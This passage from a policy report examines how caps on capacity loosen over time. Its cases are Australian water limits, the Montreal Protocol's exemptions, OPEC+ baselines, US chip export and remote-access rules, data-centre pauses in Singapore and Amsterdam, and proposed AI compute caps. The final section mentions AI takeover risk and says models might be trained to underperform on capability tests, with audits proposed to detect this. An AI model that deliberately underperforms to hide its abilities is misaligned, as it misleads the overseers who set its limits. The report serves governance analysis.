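In northern New South Wales, irrigators also use banks and channels to catch floodwater on the plain. The cap covered this water in principle, but the state didn't start to license and meter it properly until the 2020s. The cap equals what the works in place in 1993/94 would have taken, so when better measurement showed that those works had taken more floodwater than officials had thought, the limit rose along with the recorded use. A baseline that depends on past activity can therefore grow long after the baseline year, even without new construction.

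It is hard to judge the cap by how much water people took, because a severe drought lasted from about 1997 to 2009. In its worst years, diversions fell to less than half their earlier level for lack of water. Comparing actual with modelled diversions allows for the drought, but the result depends on the model.

The Basin Plan of 2012 replaced the cap with new limits that took effect in 2019 and covered groundwater, farm dams and plantations. The plan lowered the surface-water limit by 2,750 billion litres a year, or 20%. The federal government obtained most of that water by buying entitlements from willing sellers and paying for more efficient irrigation. In 2018 officials reduced the cut to 2,075 billion litres, mainly in return for engineering works that they expected to produce the same environmental benefits with less water. The groundwater limit started about 40% above the existing baseline.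 Australia thus tightened a cap on established users, which, judging by the emissions markets, is rare without cheap ways to cut. Doing so took 24 years and billions of dollars in public money.

### Ozone: extra permission that ran out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main evidence that a cap can hold while making room for newcomers. It made exceptions for unfinished factories, for manufacturers that supplied developing countries, and later for makers of asthma inhalers, but total production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered still fell almost to zero.

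The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each developed country's limits started from its 1986 production and consumption, weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The first timetable froze CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and required a 50% cut by the late 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced that cut with a ban on CFC production in developed countries from 1996, with listed exceptions.

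#### Factories under construction

The Soviet Union had new CFC factories in its five-year plan and wouldn't accept a baseline that left them out. Negotiators wrote a clause for such factories, with limits set out in Article 2. A country had to have contracted for the factory or begun building it before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and to have provided for it in national law before 1 January 1987. It had to complete the factory by the end of 1990, and the added production couldn't raise the country's consumption above half a kilogram per person, less than half of what Americans used at the time.

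The cutoff date for national law is the cleverest part because it fell more than eight months before the signing, so no government could read the final text and then order a factory that would qualify.

The treaty also added the factory's output to the country's 1986 baseline instead of giving the factory a separate allowance, so the addition shrank on the same timetable as everyone else's limits. If a country with a baseline of 100 units finished a factory that could make 10, its baseline became 110, and a 50% cut left it with 55 units instead of 50. When the limit reached zero, the factory could make nothing. Russia, which inherited most of the Soviet industry, missed the 1996 deadline and stopped production at the end of 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close its plants.

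#### Supplies for developing countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1986 but expected to need more for refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay the controls by ten years. It also let factories in developed countries exceed their own limits to supply developing countries, at first by 10% of 1986 production and later by 15%.

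These permissions were much looser than the one for unfinished factories. With roughly 4 billion people in developing countries, a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed about 1.2 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the world produced in 1986. Use in developing countries grew until the mid-1990s but stayed far below that level. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and the later amendments froze developing countries' use of CFCs in 1999 and ended it in 2010.

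The allowance for exporters had no end date at first, so a factory could in theory have kept using it after 1996. In 1999 governments agreed to replace it with a shrinking one. Its base was the amount each country had produced for this purpose from 1995 to 1997, and it fell to 80% of that in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. Governments tightened the allowance after manufacturers had come to rely on it, which the theory of time inconsistency suggests is unlikely. By then, however, the manufacturers' customers were also leaving the market.

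#### Later exemptions

| Permission | Limit on its size | Limit in time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished factories | Named conditions and 0.5 kg per person | Falls with the national baseline | Zero under the treaty from 1996, in practice from the end of 2000 |
| Exports to developing countries | 10%, later 15%, of 1986 production | None at first, then a schedule to 2010 | Zero from 2010 |
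| Inhalers and other essential uses | An amount for each approved use | Governments must apply again | Almost nothing by the mid-2010s |
| Methyl bromide for farms without a good alternative | An amount for each approved use | Governments must apply again | Down from thousands of tonnes in 2005 to almost nothing |
| Methyl bromide for quarantine | None | None | About 10,000 tonnes a year, with little change over two decades |

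The last two rows both concern methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and cargo. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005 except for approved "critical" uses. The United States began with an exemption for more than a third of its baseline, and critics feared that the exemption would become permanent. But applicants had to show each time that they had no workable alternative and were looking for one, and the approved amounts shrank from year to year. Countries did not have to apply for approval to treat cargo to keep pests from crossing borders, and they still use about as much of the gas for this as before.

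The exemption with a stated amount and a repeated test disappeared, while the one with no limit stayed about the same size for twenty years. Both covered the same chemical under the same treaty, which makes this the closest thing in the four cases to a controlled comparison. It is imperfect because farmers may have had better alternatives than quarantine inspectors, who often have to follow the importing country's rules.

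The treaty also limits HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to ozone. In 2007 governments agreed that developing countries would freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 at their average use in 2009 and 2010. Every extra tonne used in those two years would raise the later limit, and use in developing countries was growing quickly as those years approached. Rising demand for air conditioners could explain much of that growth, so it doesn't prove that anyone used more HCFCs to get a higher limit.

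#### How much cheap substitutes explain

World production of CFCs fell by more than 80% between 1986 and the late 1990s, and developing countries ended theirs in 2010 apart from small exemptions. Substitutes made this much easier. Spray cans could use other gases, and electronics factories could clean circuit boards with water or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them expected to make money from the replacements.

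But the substitutes were partly a result of the limits. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, searched for alternatives in the 1970s but slowed its research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It expanded the research again in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. A company has little reason to develop an expensive new refrigerant while the old one is cheap and legal. So the treaty and the substitutes helped each other, and assigning a definite percentage of the success to either one would mean very little.

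The differences between uses show how much substitutes mattered. The longest exemptions went to inhalers and fumigation, where replacements needed medical trials or didn't work as well. If most CFC uses had resembled inhalers, governments would probably have granted many more exemptions and faced far more pressure to loosen their narrow wording. A compute cap might lack good substitutes from the start, because more efficient algorithms replace some computation but also make the remaining computation more useful.

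The ozone treaty also had a way to estimate the global total without relying on any country's reports, which a compute cap would lack. Monitoring stations measure CFCs in the air, and scientists estimate emissions from those measurements. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

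### Oil: quotas that depend on capacity

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its allies, including Russia, limit their output to support the oil price. The wider group, OPEC+, gives each member a baseline and then applies a cut:

quota = baseline × (1 − cut)

Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains that a member with a higher baseline may produce more at the same percentage cut. If baselines follow capacity and the percentage cut stays the same, the arrangement becomes a share cap.

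Suppose the members of an oil producers' group have combined baselines of 40 million barrels a day and a cut of 10%, so they may produce 36 million. One member has a baseline of 5 million and a quota of 4.5 million. It builds new fields and gets its baseline raised to 6 million. With the same cut, its quota rises to 5.4 million and the group's total to 36.9 million. To keep the total at 36 million, the group would have to raise everyone's cut to about 12%. The member would still gain, with a quota of almost 5.3 million, but the others together would lose nearly 0.8 million. The others therefore have to accept either a higher total or lower quotas for themselves.

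#### Reasons to overstate and to build

OPEC members could claim to have more oil than they did. In the 1980s OPEC discussed reserves as one basis for quotas, and several Gulf members sharply raised their reported reserves, some to more than double, without announcing discoveries on that scale. Many analysts suspect that they did this to get larger quotas, although the earlier estimates may have been too low.

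Output figures are also disputed, so OPEC uses outside sources to assess what members produce, according to MyJoyOnline. Iraq reported output of almost 4.9 million barrels a day for October 2026, while the outside sources put it at 4.491 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. A country in Iraq's position has a reason to overstate its output, because a high figure supports its claim to capacity, and a reason to understate it, because a high figure also shows that the country is exceeding its quota.

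The other way to get a higher baseline is to build more capacity, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did. In July 2021 it blocked an agreement until the group promised to raise the UAE's baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait got increases in the same deal, so the UAE's demand for roughly 0.3 million barrels a day added about 1.6 million to the combined baselines. The UAE won further increases in its quota for 2024 and 2025.

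Despite these concessions, the UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. Its official statement referred to a review of its "current and future capacity", according to Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+*. By then the UAE could produce about 4 million barrels a day and aimed for around 5 million by 2027, while its quota had left more than 1 million unused, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026). It has since raised output to record levels.

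The order of events fits the erosion argument well. The UAE built capacity, won a concession, built more, and then asked for more than the group would give. But capacity wasn't the only cause. Simon Flowers of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie said the dispute reflected deeper political tensions between the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*. Without the first concession, the UAE might also have left in 2021, in which case flexibility kept it in the group for almost five more years.

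When a member leaves OPEC, the other members' quotas don't rise, but the cap covers less of the world's oil. The US Energy Information Administration calculated that OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35% to 31% without the UAE (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026). An international compute cap would have the same weakness if countries could withdraw, because the country building fastest would gain the most from leaving.

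#### The capacity review for 2027

OPEC+ has tried to settle these disputes through outside assessments. In November 2025 it agreed to assess every member's maximum sustainable capacity each year and to use the results for baselines from 2027, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Argus had reported earlier that year that disagreements had delayed the new baselines from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members, other organisations assessed Russia and Venezuela, and Iran relied on its own data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026).

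An annual review of capacity resembles the updating of free allowances, since whatever a member builds this year can raise its baseline next year. It improves on a review of output in that members don't have to pump oil just to keep their baselines. But capacity is harder to observe than output. When OPEC+ agreed to the review, its members had been producing under targets for more than five years, so no recent figures showed the most they could produce.

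On 29 November 2026 ministers approved the review's results as the reference for 2027 baselines but announced no new quotas. Some members asked for further talks with the consultants. Those talks are due to end by March 2027, and ministers plan to decide on production levels by 6 June 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq held up the plan because it considered its assessed capacity of 4.9 million barrels a day too low. Kazakhstan also disputed its figure.

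A more accurate audit probably wouldn't end Iraq's quota dispute with Saudi Arabia, because Iraq wants a quota larger than the capacity it claims. Its oil minister told OPEC that the country could reach a capacity of 5.2 million barrels a day, but a deputy prime minister said it was seeking a quota of 5.9 million. Saudi Arabia refused, according to Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash*, and people familiar with the talks said Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. The oil ministry denied this on 30 November and described its position as "purely technical", according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

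Setting baselines by measured capacity also disadvantages members whose capacity has fallen. Some African members' capacity has declined, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*, and Angola left the group in 2024 after a disagreement over its target. Raising baselines for members that build capacity and leaving the others unchanged would avoid such disputes, but the combined baselines could then only rise.

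### How far these cases generalise

Oil quotas need the most caution, because OPEC+ doesn't want a permanently low total. Its members restrict output to earn more from each barrel and raise the limit when they think the market can absorb more oil, so an increase may mean that the quotas worked. The case shows how members bargain over baselines, but a rise in OPEC+ output isn't evidence that a cap meant to prevent harm would rise in the same way. Oil producers also benefit directly from restraint through a higher price, whereas an AI cap would mostly benefit people who own no data centres.

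All four cases are also well known, so they aren't a random sample of caps. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and about OPEC because its disputes move the price of petrol. They rarely write about a cap that held for thirty years in a minor industry, or one that legislators abandoned in draft because they couldn't agree on newcomers. We therefore can't estimate how often caps loosen from the fact that two or three of these four did. That would require a list of every cap that governments adopted in some period, with its rule for new capacity and its total in each later year.

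The evidence on why the caps loosened is stronger, because the records often show the causes without a comparison. Engine tests show that certificates understated power, and the 2021 oil agreement lists the higher baselines. In the Murray–Darling, auditors knew about the sleeping licences before the cap began. However, all of these industries grew far more slowly than AI hardware, and their regulators usually had years to find a gap and argue about how to close it.

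## Limits on chips and data centres that governments have tried

No government appears to have capped the total computing power that AI companies may use, but several have limited where AI chips can go or how much electricity data centres can draw. These limits apply to an industry growing as fast as the one a compute cap would cover. The United States mainly wanted to keep advanced chips away from China, while Singapore and Amsterdam were short of land and electricity. Despite these different motives, they all had to decide how to treat people who wanted to add capacity.

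### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, published limits on chip exports to most of the world. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set no numerical limit for buyers in eighteen allied countries, while buyers in China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. The rule allocated each remaining country 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure described earlier, for 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and deny them after that.

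The allocation covered all three years together, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get nothing more until 2028. BIS called the allocation an installed base but planned to track it by adding up the chips licensed since the start of 2025. Chips that arrived earlier didn't count, and a country that scrapped old chips would apparently get no room back. Rhodium Group points out that chips too slow to need a licence, such as Nvidia's H20, didn't count either.

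The rule set a fixed total for each country, but the combined total was large. The middle group had more than 100 countries, and 100 allocations come to 5 million H100s, about as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had at the start of 2025. Most small countries would never have used their allocations. The rule also gave countries three ways to exceed their 790 million.

#### Agreements, small orders and approved companies

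Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100%, without lowering any other country's, if that country's government gave the United States assurances. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries. The possible increase provides leverage because it gives American negotiators something to offer.

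Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count towards the country's allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips. An official notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, explains that such quantities are well below what a company needs to train the most advanced models. That is true of one buyer, but ten buyers importing the maximum in each of the three years would bring in 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole allocation. Subsidiaries had to share their parent company's limit, which would have stopped one firm from posing as ten, but the rule did not limit the number of separate firms.

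The third opening was by far the largest. A company that met BIS's security and ownership standards could become a "national validated end user", with its own allotment in each country where BIS approved it. The allotment started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose every quarter to 5,064 million in 2027, enough for about 320,000 H100s. From the second quarter of 2026, it grew by 791 million each quarter, slightly more than a country's allocation for three years.

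None of this counted towards the country's 790 million. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called this separation perhaps the most important feature of the allocations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company without approved status, whose licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Once approved by BIS, the company gets its own allocation and stops drawing on the country's. Approving a company therefore adds a new allocation and leaves more of the country's for everyone else.

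The table shows the total of these for one country if the government signs an agreement, twenty small buyers import the maximum every year, and BIS approves up to three companies.

| What the country can import by the end of 2027 | Running total (million TPP) | In H100s | Multiple of the basic allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic allocation | 790 | 50,000 | 1 |
| With a doubled allocation | 1,580 | 100,000 | 2 |
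| With twenty small buyers as well | 3,194 | 202,000 | 4 |
| With one approved company as well | 8,258 | 523,000 | 10 |
| With three approved companies | 18,386 | 1,164,000 | 23 |

The rule set no numerical limit that would have stopped the total from reaching the figure in the last row, though few countries could have found the electricity for a million H100s by 2027, and BIS could have refused to approve a second or third company. A reader could have calculated each company's allotment for any quarter from the published schedule, but would have had to guess how many companies BIS would approve.

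Large American and allied cloud companies could apply for a different status, "universal validated end user". A company with this status could put at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and at most 25% outside the group in total. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 4 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 280,000 in Malaysia, for example. If its fleet had grown to 2.5 times its size in a year, that limit would have risen to 700,000.

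These openings fit the rule's purpose. Its drafters wanted large clusters of chips to be held by companies the United States had vetted, and cared much less about how many chips existed. On that view, 300,000 chips in an approved data centre are safer than 50,000 spread among unknown buyers. A cap meant to limit the total couldn't give approved companies these openings, because the companies best able to pass a security review also have the most compute.

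#### Why it never took effect

Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, but BIS made some of the exceptions available immediately, before the limits applied. In May 2025, shortly before the limits were due to apply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission came only in November 2026, in another rule, which states that the earlier one "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

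We therefore know how officials designed the exceptions but not how many companies would have used them, or whether BIS would have refused anyone. The withdrawal is weak evidence that fixed limits don't survive, because a new administration with different views on export policy took office a week after the rule appeared and might well have withdrawn a looser one too. The limits did have critics, though. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that they would push countries in the middle group towards open-source AI, where China contributes most, and would hurt Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

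### Chip sales to China: half of what American customers get

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced an expected refusal with a case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, an exporter has to meet several conditions, including a limit on volume. The total processing performance of a product exported to China and Macau may be at most 50% of the total that US customers have received of that product for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

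As a formula, where S is cumulative American shipments of the product:

permitted exports to China = 0.5 × S

This is a share cap. If American customers have received a million H200s, China may get up to 500,000. If American customers then receive another 200,000, an exporter can apply again under a limit of 600,000. The limit can never fall because it is based on the cumulative number of chips American customers have received.

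The limit can stop rising, however, because it applies to each product separately. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't raise the H200 limit, which will level off as American customers stop buying H200s. The rule's summary also restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the operative text doesn't repeat that condition. How much China can buy in later years will probably depend less on the 50% figure than on whether the government raises the performance threshold to allow a newer chip, which would be counted separately.

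Capping Chinese sales at a share of American sales gives the seller a reason to increase its American sales. For every two H200s Nvidia sells to American customers, it may sell one to China. If Nvidia made $10,000 on each Chinese sale, it could cut the American price by up to $5,000 and recover the difference in China, provided that Chinese buyers wanted every chip it was allowed to send. Unlike running idle chips to build up a record of use, this at least gets chips to American customers, which is what the government wants.

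Demand seems high enough for the limit to matter. The think tank IFP cites reports that by January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia could export 2 million only if American customers had taken at least 4 million. Other conditions might restrict exports sooner. Exports can't delay any American order, and the exporter can't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. According to IFP, every H200 made for export displaces production of newer B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance, so a strict reading of that condition could rule out most new production for China.

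The government also has a financial reason to allow more sales. It allowed the sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, which it collects through a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Auctioning allowances under a fixed total also raises money, but the price of each allowance falls as the government auctions more of them.

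### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Export limits depend on where chips are, but a company can use chips in another country by renting them. A Chinese developer that couldn't import H100s could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. In November, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule to stop companies from avoiding the limits this way. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

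Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and by subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It can apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to a restricted company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

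Operators need a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP, but they can apply to supply any amount, so the figure isn't a cap. Smaller supplies need no permission under this provision, and nobody adds up what different operators supply. Linked data centres count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. But twenty unconnected sites supplying 11 million TPP each would provide 220 million TPP in total, or about 14,000 H100s, without a licence.

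Katten describes the threshold as applying to access for a single restricted company, whereas Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to access for restricted "entities". If each customer has its own threshold, the gap would be larger still, because one large site could serve a hundred Chinese companies with 75,000 H100s and stay below the threshold for each of them. Limits on individual AI models have the same weakness.

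The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The first four countries are in South-East Asia, where data-centre construction has been especially fast. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, this rule sets no national totals, so how much compute these countries can add depends on how officials decide individual applications.

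The provision most relevant to a compute cap applies to data centres that are already running. Operators that supplied more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Time-inconsistency theory predicts that officials will find it hard to refuse them. If BIS refuses many of them, that will be weak evidence against the prediction, because most of the customers who lose access will be Chinese and the data centres can look for others.

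The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could use both facts.

### Singapore: a pause, then larger and larger awards

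Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, though companies could finish projects that already had approval. The country has little land and few sources of renewable energy, and data centres were using about 7% of its electricity by 2020. The government presented the measure as a pause while it worked out a policy, and never announced a permanent overall limit.

The government ended the pause in 2022 with a competition for up to 60 megawatts of new capacity. Officials judged the bids on energy efficiency and economic value. In July 2023 they awarded four bidders, including Microsoft and Equinix, about 80 megawatts, a third more than they had offered. In May 2024 the government published a plan for at least 300 megawatts more, and another 200 megawatts for operators that brought their own green energy. It opened a second competition in December 2025, for at least 200 megawatts,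 and has set aside land on Jurong Island for a data-centre park of up to 700 megawatts.

Singapore had more than 1,400 megawatts of data centres when it published the 2024 plan. The pilot award was about 6% of that, and the plan's 300 to 500 megawatts was 21% to 36%. No existing data centre had to shrink or close to make room. The wording changed from "up to" 60 megawatts to "at least" 300, so a ceiling on growth became a minimum.

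Each concession was bigger than the last, which looks like the pattern the erosion argument predicts. But the government gave reasons that would justify a higher limit even without lobbying. A limit that exists because electricity is scarce should rise when there is more of it, and Singapore plans to import low-carbon power from its neighbours. Newer data centres also need less electricity for cooling.

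Meanwhile, data centre construction boomed across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor had roughly 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024, it had well over 1,000, including sites that were under construction or that companies had committed to build. This is many times the capacity Singapore awarded in its pilot. Some operators also went to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

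Singapore's pause clearly helped Johor, but companies would probably have built a good part of this capacity in Malaysia anyway. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor, and demand for AI training, which doesn't need to be near its users, took off just as the pause was ending. Johor has since become more selective. In 2024 a state committee turned down nearly a third of applications, and in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

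### Amsterdam: a ceiling on growth that became a stop

In 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer also halted new data centres for a year. The area is one of Europe's main internet hubs, and data centres were taking up land and grid connections that the city wanted for housing and other businesses.

In 2020 Amsterdam replaced the halt with a ceiling on growth, which let data centres add at most 670 megavolt-amperes by 2030, or about 67 a year, in a few designated districts. A megavolt-ampere measures the capacity of a grid connection and is roughly equal to a megawatt. New buildings also had to meet efficiency standards. Total capacity rose every year under this policy, but the growth doesn't count as erosion because the city had published the amount and the end date in advance.

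The policy that followed was stricter. By 2023 much of the grid around Amsterdam was full, and companies of all kinds were waiting for connections. The city announced that it would refuse new data centres unless they met demanding conditions. In 2025, about five years into a ceiling meant to last ten, the city lowered it, saying it had no room for new data centres or extensions until at least 2030, apart from projects it had already agreed to.

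That is a rare case of a government tightening a limit on new capacity in a growing industry. The burden fell only on companies that hadn't built yet. Electricity use can also keep rising for years after such a stop, because data centre operators often reserve a larger connection than they need at first and fill it gradually. These unused connections work much like the sleeping water licences in Australia.

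It is harder to tell in the Dutch case than in Singapore's whether construction moved elsewhere. The largest Dutch data centres are in the north of the country, in Eemshaven and around Middenmeer, but Google and Microsoft had chosen those places before 2019 for their space and power supply. Meta planned the best-known later project, a data centre of about 200 megawatts in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, but dropped it in 2022 after strong opposition. That year the national government also blocked new sites above 10 hectares and 70 megawatts for nine months, then confined them to the two northern areas. Singapore could not block construction in Johor in this way, because Johor is in Malaysia.

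### What carries over to a cap adopted for safety

Congress made newcomers buy sulphur dioxide allowances from existing holders, but none of these governments did the same with computing capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule gave approved companies separate allotments, the China rule lets exports grow with domestic sales, and both cities either admitted new data centres alongside existing ones or turned them away. In a fast-growing industry, officials seem to find it easier to add capacity or refuse it than to take it from companies that already have it. Nobody has tried a market in compute allowances, so these cases don't show that one would fail.

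The American rules show that a legal limit can be set in units of computing power and tied to something officials can check. BIS multiplied each chip's rating by the number of chips on a licence. A limit on chips or megawatts alone would have allowed more computing power as chips improved. BIS could use this measure because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced chips and must ask permission to export them. A domestic cap would need a similar checkpoint for sales within the country, which don't require an export application.

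The results of export controls don't carry over directly to a safety cap because the two have different purposes. American export policy aims to keep the country ahead of China, so growth in American computing power counts as a success, and the 50% rule even rewards it. A safety cap would have to limit the American total as well. It would also face different politics, because it would fall on some of the richest companies in the country, whereas most of the companies that export controls shut out are foreign and have no vote in the United States. Even so, Nvidia's interest in selling abroad has made export limits hard to keep.

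Grid limits have almost the opposite problem. They apply to domestic companies and address an obvious scarcity, but they cover data centres that train AI models and those that store photographs alike. When a developer builds in Johor instead of Singapore, Singapore's grid gets the relief it needed. A cap meant to slow the most capable AI systems would fail in that case, because the same chips would be running a few kilometres away.

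There is also very little evidence so far, because the 50% rule is less than a year old and BIS began to apply the remote-access threshold only weeks ago. The first useful evidence on the 50% rule will be how many H200s BIS licenses for China, compared with American shipments, and whether the next generation of chips gets the same treatment once Chinese buyers lose interest in the H200.

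## Proposed compute caps and what they say about new capacity

Several groups have drafted compute limits meant to make AI safer or more efficient. No government has applied any of them, so the drafts can't show whether a limit would hold. Most would let companies and countries keep building data centres but restrict what happens inside them.

### A 15% limit on work that improves models

Larsen and Dean's scheme is the proposal closest to a working cap. An AI company would first log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make its models more capable, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. The company would then move compute away from capabilities work and towards serving customers and safety research. A company could do this voluntarily at first, and a regulator could later require it.

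The definition of capabilities work covers any job that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Larsen and Dean's example company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. They add 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on, for a total of 66%. The rest is 19% for the remaining customers, 4% for classifiers that monitor for misuse, 4% for other research and 7% for idle chips.

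These shares add up to 100% only if they include idle chips. New racks count as idle, so on the natural reading they count toward the total even before they do any work, and the 15% is taken from that total.

Suppose a cap lets a company use 15% of its compute for capabilities work, and counts chips that aren't yet running. A company with 100 units receives 25 more, which will take three months to install. Its limit rises from 15 units to 18.75, so it can immediately move 3.75 units of running chips from customers to research. But if the cap didn't count idle chips, companies would have a reason to switch them on early for worthless jobs, so excluding them isn't obviously better.

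Larsen and Dean estimate a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, whereas the 19 months calculated earlier is the delay to research compute. These delays can differ because AI progress also depends on researchers and on ideas they already have.

They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more durable system in place. If governments do so on time, the rising total does little damage, because the permitted amount will still be well below its level before the cap. But if the new system is a year late, the company will have more compute for capabilities research than it started with, even though its published share will still be 15%.

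Audit error could also let a company use more compute than it reports. Larsen and Dean don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. Growth in capacity would take more than four months to add as much.

The result also depends on how the company converts different chips into a common unit. Suppose half of a 100-unit fleet consists of new chips that do 50% more research than their rating implies. If the company runs all 15 units of its capabilities work on those chips, that work actually amounts to 22.5 units out of 125, or 18% rather than 15%. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders look for this kind of discrepancy.

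They worry most about misclassified jobs and compute outside the company, because a company can end up with either without anyone planning to deceive. A cap on a company's own compute does little if an outside firm can open a data centre, generate training data there and sell it to the company. In August, AI Futures Project proposed that companies under its own scheme shouldn't buy any AI-generated data from outside.

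### Minimum shares that follow measured capability

That August proposal limits capabilities work indirectly, through the minimum shares for customers and published safety research described earlier, which leave 5% of compute for capabilities. It assumes that safety research would also advance capabilities by as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is closer to 10%. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to tolerate if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the publication rules seemed to work.

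New data centres raise the permitted amount under this proposal, as they do under the 15% cap. Unlike the 15% cap, this proposal would have the government measure how capable the best models are, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums. These adjustments could correct for better algorithms as well as new chips, which no fixed amount of compute can do.

The adjustments would look small in percentage points but would have to be large in effect. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and may use 5 for capabilities work. A year later it has 250 units and may use 12.5. To get back to 5, the government has to raise the combined minimum from 95% to 98%, and then to 99.2% the following year if growth continues at that rate. Each increase takes away more than half of what the company could otherwise use. At 99.2%, an auditing error of one percentage point would exceed the whole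 allowance, so a share cap is hardest to enforce when it has to be strict.

A company whose models score well would also face tighter limits, so it has the same reason to hide its progress as Weitzman's factory manager does. AI Futures Project thinks companies might train models to underperform on tests of AI research. It suggests that auditors fine-tune the models on such tasks to bring out their real ability, and use AI systems to review the companies' research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

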